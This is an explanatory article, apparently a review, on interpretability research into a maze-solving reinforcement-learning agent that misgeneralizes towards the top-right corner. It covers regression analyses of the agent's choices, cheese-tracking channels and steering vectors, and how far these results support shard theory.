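The strict selection view may have few defenders. One reader replied to Turner that nobody seems to hold it, because it would imply that a network that had memorized every training level would nearly always win. The rule "head for the top right, then for the cheese" is also close to optimal in training. The mouse can take a few extra steps when the cheese lies down a side branch, but at a discount of 0.999 per step, ten wasted steps reduce the reward by only about 1%. Selection for reward would hardly distinguish this rule from pure cheese-seeking, so a looser version of the view could allow for an agent that sometimes leaves the cheese behind. Mixed behaviour in the test mazes would therefore be clearer evidence against the agent having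 a single goal than against the selection view.

### Questions published before the results

Less than two weeks before the team published its first results, Turner invited outsiders to predict them, writing as TurnTrout in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and its members had recorded their own predictions as they went to guard against hindsight bias. Turner promised to publish the findings whether or not they confirmed his initial hunches.

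Readers first described in their own words where they thought the agent would go when the cheese was somewhere new, and which features of a maze would matter. They then gave probabilities for a long list of statements. The main ones were these:

| Subject | Statement that readers gave a probability for |
|---|---|
| Goals in the network | It has one objective that it plans over; or it has several goals that contexts activate; or it has something stranger than either (the three probabilities had to add up to 100%) |
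| Sub-policies | The team will conclude that the policy combines at least two, one for the cheese and one for the corner |
| Removing a goal | An edit can cut cheese-finding by 50, 70, 90 or 99% without reducing arrivals at the corner by more than a quarter |
| Steering | In at least 75% of mazes, changing at most 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10% of the activations can send the agent to a range of chosen places |
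| Retraining | Less than 10% of the original computation can turn the network into a pure cheese-seeker |
| Actor and critic | At decision squares, the actor's most probable move is the one the critic rates highest at least 25, 50, 75, 95 or 99.5% of the time |
| Distances | The mouse is more likely to take the cheese when a given distance is shorter, other things being equal (ten distances, each with its own probability) |

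The answers about goals differed widely. Four readers estimated the probability that the agent had a single objective, at 0.5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The same four gave probabilities from 5% to 99% for something stranger than either a single objective or several contextual goals. The reader who chose 99% declined to give a figure for several contextual goals because it depended on the definition. Readers agreed more in their open answers. Most expected the mouse to head for the top right unless the cheese was close, usually because of the training levels or the network's architecture. Predicting a mixture of the two behaviours was therefore neither surprising nor unique to shard theory.

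The item about the actor and critic follows from Turner's argument about reward. The CoinRun actor and critic had learned different proxies, but one might expect a fully trained actor to choose the move to the square its critic rates highest. One reader thought it 65% likely that the maze agent's actor and critic would agree on 95% or more of decision squares, and another thought it 15% likely.

Another commenter noted that forecasters can explain away a wrong forecast and keep the assumption behind it unless they write down what they would expect if the assumption were true and what they would expect if it were false. The published list is open to this criticism because TurnTrout did not specify which answers shard theory favoured. The clearest exception is the straight-line distance to the cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that the only behavioural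 experiment Turner had proposed before the project began was to check whether this distance affects the mouse's choice after allowing for the length of the path. The team used shard theory to predict that it would.

### Predicting 5,239 choices

The team gave its fullest account of the mouse's choices in October 2023, in the paper version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. It ran the 5 by 5 network once in each of 10,000 random mazes. Because the mazes have no loops, the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner start out together and can separate only once, at the decision square. The team discarded mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, since these have no decision square. It also discarded mazes with cheese inside the historical cheese region, because it wanted to know how the agent behaved in new situations. That left 5,239 mazes.

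The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, although it had never found cheese outside the region during training. When it missed the cheese, it often went to the top-right corner, but in some mazes it settled well below the corner instead. The statistics don't capture this third outcome, because they record only whether the mouse got the cheese. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions to a two-goal pattern but later decided this was a mistake.

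To predict that outcome from the layout of a maze, the team used logistic regression. This method turns a weighted sum of features into a probability p:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature of the maze, such as a distance, and each b is a coefficient fitted to the data. If a distance has a negative coefficient, the mouse is less likely to get the cheese as that distance grows. The team also penalized large coefficients, which tends to reduce the coefficients of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They fitted the model to 80% of the mazes, measured its accuracy on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

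With three features, the regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes. Always guessing "cheese" would have been correct in 71.4%, so the regression made about 38% fewer errors. The team took this as evidence that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts and doesn't pick between them at random. The result does show that the choice depends heavily on the maze. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the moves are partly random and the mouse can end up in different places when it runs the same maze twice.

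### Three distances that predict the choice

The team had started with eleven features. Ten were distances between landmarks in the maze, measured in a straight line or along the path. It first tested how well each one alone predicted the outcome, compared with the baseline of 71.4%.

| Distance | Accuracy, straight line | Accuracy, along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to the 5 by 5 region | 77.5% | 73.5% |
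| Cheese to the top-right square | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Cheese to the decision square | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Decision square to the top-right square | 71.2% | 70.9% |
| Decision square to the 5 by 5 region | 70.8% | 70.8% |

All three distances from the cheese helped predict the agent's choices, and each worked better when measured in a straight line than along a path through the maze. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help by itself. The eleventh feature, the distance from the cheese to the bottom left of the game grid, also did no better than the baseline.

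Some of these distances are bound to be correlated. For example, the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square, so its length is the sum of the distances from that square to the cheese and to the corner. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of correlated features, and may even give a coefficient the wrong sign. The team therefore looked for distances whose coefficients kept the same sign. It put the six useful distances into one regression, which was 84.1% accurate, and repeated the fit on 2,000 random divisions of the data. It reported that only three distances kept their sign throughout. Those three alone gave the accuracy of 82.4%.

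| Stable predictor | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path from the decision square to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The paper does not give the units of these distances, so a reader cannot use the coefficients to calculate the probability for a particular maze. The team also warned against relying on the size of the coefficients, and based its conclusions on their signs and stability.

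The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most by far. Leaving it out lowers accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. In one of the team's two example mazes, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to collect cheese near the top right. In the other, where the cheese is farther from the top right, the mouse will not make a detour of even two squares. All the cheese the mouse found in training was at the top right, so this fits shard theory's claim that a goal has more influence in situations like those in which reward strengthened it.

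A lack of skill could produce a similar pattern. The mouse seldom needed to go down or left in training, so it might be worse at reaching cheese in other parts of the maze. For this reason, one reader who answered Turner's questions predicted that performance would drop faster in those directions. But an agent that can cross mazes 25 squares wide should manage a two-square detour, so lack of skill probably isn't the full explanation.

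### Why the March figures were different

The online post of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, published in March 2023, included an earlier analysis. In it, the regression was 83.3% accurate and the baseline 69.1%, so the regression made about 46% fewer errors. The baseline is lower than in the later analysis because the team used a different sample, with 8,000 mazes for fitting and 2,000 for checking, in which the mouse reached the cheese slightly less often. If the 69.1% refers only to the 2,000 mazes used for checking, chance could just about explain the difference between the two baselines.

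The March regression also had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5 by 5 region. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the region was farther away. The team had expected the opposite, reasoning that a mouse far from the region is in a situation less like the ones where it found cheese in training. A reader warned that correlated features can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading. The team reanalysed the data, concluded that the feature was probably a statistical artifact and dropped it.

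Another reader had a simpler explanation for the positive sign. If a long walk to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to choose it, a long walk to the corner should also make the mouse less likely to go there. The October regression with six distances hints at this effect, with a positive coefficient of 1.142 for the path from the cheese to the corner. If the path from the decision square to the cheese stays the same length, the path from the cheese to the corner gets longer only when the corner is farther from the decision square. The coefficient could therefore reflect the mouse being less inclined to walk to a distant corner. The correlations make this uncertain, but the team may have discarded a real influence on the mouse's choice along with the artifacts.

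### Why straight-line distance matters to the theory

Discounting depends on the number of steps to a reward. Suppose the cheese is four squares to the right of the mouse in two different mazes. The mouse can reach it in 4 steps in the first maze, but a wall in the second forces it to take 30. At a discount of 0.999 per step, the 10-point reward is worth 9.96 in the first maze and 9.70 in the second. The network sees the whole maze at once, so the mouse doesn't need to be near the cheese to notice it. An agent that weighed its options by discounted reward would therefore respond to the length of the path and not to the straight-line distance.

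Under shard theory, how close the cheese looks can affect the agent's choices. During the last few moves before each reward, the cheese was close to the mouse in the image, so training may have built a circuit that responds to nearby cheese whether or not a wall is in between. The October paper describes the agent's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness. Its regression supports this, since straight-line distance to the cheese has a negative coefficient even when path length is included.

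However, other theories could lead to the same prediction. Each layer of a convolutional network passes information only a short distance across the picture, so the network has difficulty counting the steps along a winding path. An agent with a single goal that estimates path length poorly might also rely on straight-line distance to the cheese. One reader who answered Turner's questions expected straight-line distance to matter and path length not to, because a convolutional network can easily learn to approach nearby cheese in any part of the picture. This reader had talked to the team about its results and may have been influenced by them. If straight-line distance affects the mouse's choice, that is evidence that the agent doesn't calculate discounted reward accurately, but weaker evidence that it has shards.

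### How strong is the effect?

The statistical evidence for the effect is weak. Removing the straight-line distance to the cheese from the regression lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or 7 mazes in 1,000. By comparison, the features the team left out as uninterpretable had together added 1.7 points. Removing the path distance from the decision square to the cheese lowers accuracy by only 0.5 points, so the two distances are about equally useful by this measure.

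Path distance and straight-line distance are hard to tell apart because long paths usually lead to distant places. The team measured the overlap with the variance inflation factor, which shows how much correlations among the features increase the uncertainty of a coefficient, and treated values above 4 as a warning. In the regression with six distances, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a factor of 5.16, which means that the other five distances could predict 81% of its variation. When two features overlap this much, removing either one reduces accuracy only slightly, so the loss can't establish whether the mouse responds to both or to only one.

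The team had better evidence for the effect of path length from mazes it edited by hand. When it lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the relevant straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese. This also addresses an alternative in Turner's questionnaire, that path length predicts the outcome only because a longer path gives a randomly moving agent more chances to go astray. The team could read the actor's probabilities at the decision square, before the mouse had taken any steps along the path. Changing the straight-line distance without changing the path is harder, and the team's attempts gave mixed results. The team was highly confident that path length influences the mouse, but more cautious about straight-line distance.

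There are two further reasons for caution. The paper states that the coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese never changed sign, but lists it as 0.523 in the six-distance regression. This may be a misprint, since the coefficient with three distances is −0.516. If it is not, the sign does depend on which other distances are in the regression. Turner also acknowledged, in the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, that when the team repeated the analysis on a second set of 10,000 runs, this distance did not help in some of the regressions. The team could not explain why.

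Turner's team also ran the three-distance regression on 13 networks, including the 5 by 5 network, that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese regions 3 to 15 squares wide. Each regression used about 550 mazes. The team left out the networks trained on the two smaller regions because those networks did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares.

| Predictor | Networks with a negative coefficient | Zero | Positive | Range |
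|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 13 | 0 | 0 | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Path from the decision square to the cheese | 13 | 0 | 0 | −1.606 to −0.276 |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 9 | 3 | 1 | −0.745 to 0.150 |

The straight-line distance to the cheese had no effect or the opposite effect in four of the 13 networks, and in two more its coefficient was smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. The largest effect, a coefficient of −0.745, was in the 5 by 5 network. The team had looked at only that network when it began, so it did not pick it for its large effect, but the choice made the effect look more typical than it is.

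With only 550 mazes per network, some of this variation must be noise. But the other two predictors had the expected sign in every network on the same amount of data, so all these agents probably go to the cheese more often when it is near the top right and when the path to it is short. Straight-line distance to the cheese, which Turner had singled out for testing before the project began, may have little or no influence in many of them.

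## 2023–2024: finding and editing the cheese signals inside the network

The distances in a maze predict fairly well whether the mouse will take the cheese, but they don't show how the network chooses. To test shard theory's claim that circuits can be altered separately, Turner's team looked for the circuits behind cheese-seeking and edited activations while the network ran. Other researchers had already edited a CoinRun network with a similar aim.

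### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a small convolutional network on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and looked for the parts that recognise objects. They measured how much each activation in the third of its five convolutional layers contributed to the critic's value estimate, then summarised these contributions as a few directions, or weighted combinations of channels. In this network, each direction was close to a single channel. One direction responded to saws, another to coins and another to enemies moving left.

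To blind the agent to saws, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the saw direction. If a is the list of activations at one position and v is the direction, the edited layer in effect receives

a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

This removes the component of *a* along *v* and leaves the rest unchanged. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it.

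| Version of the agent or game | Levels lost to saws | To left-moving enemies | To right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Agent blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Agent blinded to left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The saw edit was precise, since the agent died on saws 34 times as often but avoided enemies as well as before. The other edit also increased deaths from right-moving enemies, but this may not be a flaw in the edit, because enemies can change direction.

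The edit only partly blinded the agent to saws. It caused about 39% as many extra saw deaths as making the saws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around half, but the researchers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws.

Their work also gave some indication of whether the maze network would be interpretable. Two researchers rated the interpretability of features in networks trained on different numbers of levels. On average, they could interpret 20% of the features after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000, the number Langosco and colleagues used for the maze agents. These ratings were subjective, and the researchers could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on.

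The size of the maze network was less encouraging, because its cheese signals could be spread over several of its 15 convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues had deliberately used five convolutional layers instead of twelve in their own network, which concentrated the object detectors in one layer. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study of a Heist agent, copied this choice.

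### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Turner's team worked with the activations about halfway through the maze network, after eight convolutional layers. By that point the network has reduced the 64 by 64 picture to 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The largest mazes are 25 squares wide, so each activation corresponds to a patch about one and a half squares across.

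Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, looked through these channels and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The positive values moved when the cheese moved. Grietzer then set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes, which slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and had no other visible effect. The team inspected all 128 channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese's location.

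Someone choosing channels by eye could miss one that carries information about the cheese in a form they would not recognise, or pick one that visibly follows the cheese but has little effect on what the mouse does. The team therefore needed to find out what the rest of the network did with these 11 channels.

### Swapping in activations from another maze

The team's hypothesis was that the 11 channels affect the mouse's actions only by carrying the position of the cheese. If so, nothing else about the maze that produced their activations should matter. Resampling tests this in four steps:

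1. Generate a second maze with different walls but with the cheese at the same place on the screen.
2. Run the network on the second maze and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on the original maze as far as the same layer, and replace its 11 channels with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish its calculation and compare the action probabilities with the original ones.

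The hypothesis predicts no change. If the cheese is somewhere else in the second maze, the mouse should act as if the cheese were there.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports the result at the decision squares of 200 mazes. The mouse's most probable action changed in 40% of cases when the saved activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's position, but they also carry something else that affects the choice.

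The preferred action stayed the same in 60% of cases even when the resampled activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere. This does not necessarily contradict the hypothesis, because the new position might have called for the same first move. The mouse also often ignores real cheese far from the top right, and it treated resampled cheese similarly, heading for the top right in most examples where the activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right. The other 117 channels still came from the original maze, so they could have contained information about the real cheese.

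A second measurement was less favourable. For 30 mazes, the team calculated how much resampling changed the action probabilities, averaged across all free squares. It did the same for 11 channels picked at random from the rest.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

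The position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels, as the hypothesis predicts. But 70% of the effect of replacing those channels' activations remained when the cheese stayed in place. Replacing them with activations that should have been equivalent changed behaviour more than replacing random channels did.

These results were weaker than Turner had expected. The team suspected that the channels it had picked had an unusually large influence on the actions, so any disturbance to them would have a larger effect. To check this, it compared channel 55 with a randomly chosen channel, 52. Resampling channel 55 changed the probabilities by 0.18% when the cheese was in the same place and by 0.31% when it was elsewhere, compared with 0.06% in both cases for channel 52.

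The average is also a crude measure. Most squares in a maze are in corridors with one sensible way forward, so completely changing the mouse's choice at a single junction barely affects the average. A reader of the team's online post suggested weighting each square by how often the mouse would visit it. The test at decision squares avoids much of this problem and is more relevant to the mouse's goals, but the team reported a random-channel control only for the averages.

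### Sending the mouse elsewhere with one number

If channel 55 carries the position of the cheese, changing the position it encodes should redirect the mouse. Turner tested this by setting one activation in the channel to +5.5 at a chosen location. The mouse often walked to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although the edit changed only one of 32,768 activations.

The mouse still had to find its way there around the walls. The edit supplied only a destination, so later parts of the network must have combined it with information about the maze to choose each move. The edit could have failed. As the team pointed out, if the network had used the position of the cheese to work out where the top right was, a false position might have left the mouse unable to navigate.

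The edit's value of +5.5 was much stronger than a natural signal, since channel 55 normally reaches only about 0.6 at the cheese. The team had chosen +5.5 by hand, using a single maze. It also tried setting the whole channel to −0.2, a typical background value, except for one large value at the target. The result was nearly the same, but the real cheese attracted the mouse slightly less, probably because this edit had erased the cheese's signal from the channel.

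Retargeting worked best near the route from the bottom left to the top right. A member of the team guessed that, in the largest mazes, editing about 11 activations would send the mouse to the top-left corner about 50% of the time and to the bottom-right corner about 14% of the time. Both guesses are below the threshold for steering in Turner's questionnaire, which was 75% of mazes.

### What the path score hides

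The team later measured retargeting with a score called the normalized path probability. There is only one shortest route from the starting square to any other square. If that route has t steps and the policy gives the correct action a probability of p₁ at the first step, p₂ at the second and so on, the score is

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities. A policy that always took the correct step would score 1, and one that chose evenly among the five actions would score 0.2. The mean lets us compare near and distant squares fairly, since even a good policy is less likely to complete a long route without a wrong move.

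The team removed the cheese from each maze, targeted every free square in turn and averaged the scores. In mazes 13 squares wide, the average was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when it edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 for each.

These scores are not success rates. On a single ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means that the mouse has a 0.647¹⁰ chance of walking directly to the target, or about 1.3%. A score of 0.695 means a chance of about 2.6%, so the small difference in score doubles the chance of a direct walk. The mouse can also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, so it reaches the target more often than these percentages suggest, but we can't calculate how much more often from the score.

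The score also depended heavily on the target square. After an edit to seven of the channels, it was about 0.9 for squares on the route to the top-right corner but below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route. The mouse would probably have walked along the route without any edit, so retargeting explains little of the high scores there. To account for this, the team divided each score by the unedited policy's score for the same square. The ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where scores were low.

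No edit worked as well as putting real cheese on the target square. The team concluded that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they had not found. This is plausible, since the CoinRun network also had more than one way of detecting saws. But some of the gap may come from the crudeness of the edits. Changing one activation per channel poorly imitates the signal from real cheese, which can affect up to 100 activations in each channel at this layer.

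### Subtracting the cheese

The first edit that Turner's team tried was simpler and did not depend on knowing what any channel did. For each maze, it ran the network twice with the mouse on the starting square, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference between the activations. If A stands for all 32,768 activations at the chosen layer, the cheese vector is

v_cheese = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese)

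The team then subtracted this fixed vector at every step, wherever the mouse had moved to. Writing A for the activations at the current step, the network continued its calculation from

A′ = A − v_cheese

Suppose the layer had only two activations, (5, 2) with the cheese and (1, 3) without it. The cheese vector is then (4, −1). Subtracting it on the starting square gives (1, 3), the same activations as without cheese. Later the mouse is next to the cheese and the activations are (6, 7), so subtraction gives (2, 8). Without the cheese they might have been (2, 6). The edit then removes the effect of the cheese on the first activation but not on the second, because the nearby mouse has changed how the second activation responds to the cheese.

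In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The mouse became much more likely to turn towards the top right. Adding random numbers of a similar size to the activations made the mouse move incoherently, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the change.

The team first thought the vector might represent a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the mouse pursue cheese more often, but it had almost no effect. A vector from one maze should also have worked in any other, but it worked only if the cheese in the second maze was within about two squares of the same position.

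Grietzer proposed that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one place in the picture. Adding it would then give the network no new information, because the network can already detect the cheese. In several mazes, the agent behaved almost identically whether the team subtracted the vector or removed the cheese from the picture. Because there were exceptions, the team described Grietzer's proposal as an important approximation but not the whole explanation.

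The structure of the network supports Grietzer's proposal. Each activation at this layer depends on only part of the picture. If the mouse is far enough from the cheese at the start and later on, no activation depends on both, and subtracting the vector must give exactly the same result as removing the cheese. The results can differ only when the mouse and cheese are fairly close together, as in one of the team's exceptions, where the maze was only five squares wide.

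### Adding the corner

At the end of March 2023, Turner described a second vector. A colleague had doubted that the method was general, since the team had only one vector that worked, and Turner had failed to find others in January. But Grietzer had since noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had a path to the extreme top-right corner of the picture. Turner therefore edited a maze to open such a path, left the mouse and cheese where they were, and calculated

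v_corner = A(maze with a path to the extreme corner) − A(original maze)

(The October paper's main text prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its appendix agrees with Turner's post.)

Adding this vector while the mouse moved through the original maze often drew it to the top-right corner, even in mazes where it had previously settled well below that corner. In one maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding the full vector had a strong one. The policy still made sense with ten times the vector, but not with twenty. The vector usually had less effect in small mazes.

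Subtracting the corner vector did almost nothing, which Turner could not explain. The two vectors were therefore asymmetrical in opposite ways.

| Vector | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Almost none | The mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right corner | The mouse goes to the corner more often | Almost none |

The cheese vector mainly works when subtracted, and the top-right vector when added. This makes more sense if both vectors represent things in the picture. The cheese is already there, so an edit can hide it but has little to add. An edit can add a path to the extreme corner, but there is no such path to hide. The October paper suggests instead that the network keeps track of how much priority to give the top-right corner, and that the vector raises this priority. If so, subtracting the vector should lower it.

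The results of using a corner vector from one maze in another also fit this explanation. A vector from one large maze worked well in a second. In a third, it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. When Turner added a vector from a very small maze in a large one, the mouse went competently to the middle. The game draws small mazes in the centre of the picture and surrounds them with walls, so the top right of a small maze is near the middle of a large one.

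A reader of Turner's post suggested another reason the vector could transfer. It might change how much weight the network gives to different circuits without itself specifying a route. If so, a vector from a small maze should have worked just as well, unless the weighting also depends on position.

After the 5 by 5 network, Turner tested the cheese vector on the other 14 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Beforehand, Turner gave an 80% probability that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the one trained on a 2 by 2 region. With the 6 by 6 network, adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze, so the asymmetry may be partly a matter of degree. Turner hoped that the same method would work on language models, and later tried it.

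### A motivation or a location?

The team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivations". In the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, a reader asked why the channel did not simply encode the agent's belief about where the cheese was. That belief should change when the cheese moves. If the channel encodes it, editing the channel could send the agent to the wrong place without changing its goal, just as secretly moving the pin on a driver's map can misdirect the driver without changing the reason for the trip.

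Grietzer replied that several of the channels encode where the cheese is, but that each also appears to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese when it sees it in certain situations. Those situations seem to differ slightly from channel to channel.

Some evidence supported this. Editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner, and another member of the team found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. But channel 88, which Grietzer also gave as an example, had much the same effect as channel 55. The team said it did not yet understand how the rest of the network used any of these channels.

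Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" meant any part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a target, where the target is at the cheese's location when the maze contains cheese. Under this definition, changing where the agent takes the cheese to be would count as changing its motivation. Turner also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of operations that don't look motivational by themselves, so a channel that only marks a location can still be part of one.

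The reader agreed about the last point but thought the distinction mattered for control, because changing a belief in a more capable agent that makes complicated plans would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour, such as putting all the red balls in a blue basket. The reader used the word "values" only for parts of an agent, if there are any, that could be changed to produce such behaviour reliably. Turner agreed that retargeting was not a practical way to control very advanced AI, and was more interested in learning how training forms motivations.

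Turner's definition is coherent, but it makes motivations too easy to find, because any signal about the cheese that affects where the mouse goes is part of one. Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun network had a feature for coins, although agents with ordinary CoinRun training generally run past a coin that isn't at the end of the level. A network can therefore detect an object that its agent doesn't pursue, so finding an object detector is weak evidence about the agent's goals.

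A better test is whether an edit can change how strongly the mouse seeks the cheese without changing where the cheese appears to be. Adding the cheese vector was an attempt to do this, but it failed on the 5 by 5 network. The evidence therefore suggests that the edits mostly changed what the network perceived. It doesn't rule out a separate motivation later in the network, where it combines the cheese's position with the maze's layout.

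Another reader proposed subtracting the cheese vector at successive layers to find where the network begins to choose its moves. In the input picture, the subtraction would erase the cheese. It should keep working while the network is still interpreting the picture and stop working once the network has begun to choose. The team had tried subtracting the vector at every available layer, but only to pick one that looked interesting, so the reader's question remained open.

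### Channels for up and right

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* (2023), a project from the ARENA training programme for AI safety researchers, examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. The researcher made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the path to the cheese went up in one and right in the other, and found that the activations of channel 121 differed greatly between them. Across these two mazes and rotated copies of them, the channel's activations added up to more than 35 when the path led up and to no more than 10.4 when it led in any other direction. Channel 73 did the same for paths to the right.

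The researcher then collected decision squares where the total for channel 73 was above 30, which should mean "go right".

| What happened at the decision square | Cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese was to the right and the mouse went right | 98% | 33% |
| The corner was to the right and the mouse went right | 0% | 65% |
| The mouse went another way | 2% | 2% |

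The mouse followed the channel equally often in both kinds of maze. In mazes like those from training, a high value in the channel reliably indicated the way to the cheese, but in the other mazes it usually indicated the way to the corner. So the final layers seem to work as they did in training, with the mistake arising in earlier layers. The comparison is imperfect because decision squares are closer to the cheese on average when the cheese is in its usual region.

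The researcher tested whether channel 121 causes the mouse to go up by setting it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before. It succeeded in 157 mazes where the original had failed, and failed in 35 where the original had succeeded. This difference is far larger than the randomness of the policy could explain. It confirms that the channel pushes the mouse upwards, but it doesn't show that the edit corrected the mouse's goal, because a mouse that goes up less often will tend to reach the bottom right more often whatever its goal.

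The researcher suggested that many components each push for an action, some responding to the cheese and others to the top right, and that the last layers add up these pushes, so the stronger side determines the action. The researcher agreed with a reader that this was essentially shard theory's account. But channels 121 and 73 can each indicate the direction of the cheese in one maze and of the corner in the next, so by this stage the network has at least partly merged its two goals into shared direction signals.

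### Mazes without cheese or walls

In 2024 two more projects returned to the 5 by 5 network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's output. In one maze without cheese, the mouse went up with a probability of more than 80%. The training mazes might have just taught the mouse to go up, so they built a maze where the way to the top right began with a move to the left. The mouse went left with a probability of 96%, so at least in that maze, it was following a route to the top right rather than just preferring to go up.

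In another maze, the cheese was at the bottom left, but the saliency map highlighted a broad area at the top right and gave the cheese little weight. Trim and Grayston wondered whether the top-right corner was a subgoal on the way to the cheese, so they placed the mouse there to see whether it would then turn back for the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. This is evidence against a subgoal, though they tested only one maze.

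They also tried to interpret the layer that contains channel 55 without choosing channels in advance. They grouped positions in the grid that had similar values across their 128 activations, then coloured the picture by group. In the first layer, this method clearly separated the mouse, the cheese, straight paths and corners. At the channel-55 layer, one of their grouping methods put most positions in a single group and left the rest on their own. The cheese-tracking channels are unusually easy to interpret, but most of the layer remains unexplained.

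In September 2024, a participant in an AI alignment course tested the mouse in a maze with no walls or cheese. The mouse headed for the top right only when it was near an edge or corner, and in the middle it moved in no clear direction. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves sharply near the cheese and hardly at all far away. This fits the regression results on distance, but the network had never trained in a maze without walls, so its behaviour there may not be typical.

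The researcher also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from the activations whether the maze contained cheese. They were almost perfect at most layers, wherever the mouse was. Their success in an empty maze is unsurprising, because cheese has a distinctive colour. It rules out a failure to detect cheese as the reason for the mouse's indifference to distant cheese, though it doesn't show that the network uses the information. The presence of cheese changed the activations most in the later layers, and the change grew as the mouse approached. The dependence on distance therefore probably arises in the second half of the network, after the layer that Turner's team edited.

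### How separate are the two goals?

Turner's team could subtract the cheese vector and add the corner vector at the same time:

A′ = A − v_cheese + v_corner

In the team's examples, the mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had worked independently. The team had expected the edits to interfere. But at this layer, each vector mostly alters the activations around one place in the picture, so when the cheese is far from the top right, the two vectors barely overlap and have little opportunity to interfere. Their independence would be strong evidence for separate circuits if they altered the same activations.

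The best evidence that cheese-seeking is separable is that an edit can almost completely suppress it while the mouse continues to navigate well. At decision squares, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese by 96% and made a turn towards the corner more likely. Removing the cheese from the picture would have much the same effect, so this shows that the cheese signal is separable, but not necessarily that the motivation that responds to it is.

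None of these studies found an edit that stops the mouse from seeking the corner but leaves its pursuit of cheese intact. Subtracting the corner vector failed to do this, and setting the "go up" channel to zero weakened a signal that the mouse also uses to reach cheese. When the ARENA researcher set the 16 most important channels of the last convolutional layer to zero in one maze, the mouse's action probabilities changed considerably, but it would still have gone to the cheese. This was a rough test, because zero is an abnormal value for some of those channels, but it suggests that the network spreads the information behind its choices over many more channels than anyone had identified.

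## 2023: how far the maze results favour shard theory

Turner's team looked for shards in the maze network, and Turner thought they had found them. The network has cheese signals that an experimenter can edit, and the mouse's choices depend on the maze. But these findings favour shard theory only to the extent that they were unexpected under other accounts of the network. The questions Turner published as TurnTrout before the results are the best record of what people expected.

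### Scoring the published questions

Turner promised a retrospective with the team's own answers, and the March post of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* also promised a review of the predictions. Neither seems to have appeared. When a reader asked about two unanswered questions, Turner said that the team did not have answers to every question on the list and had included some to avoid giving away its findings.

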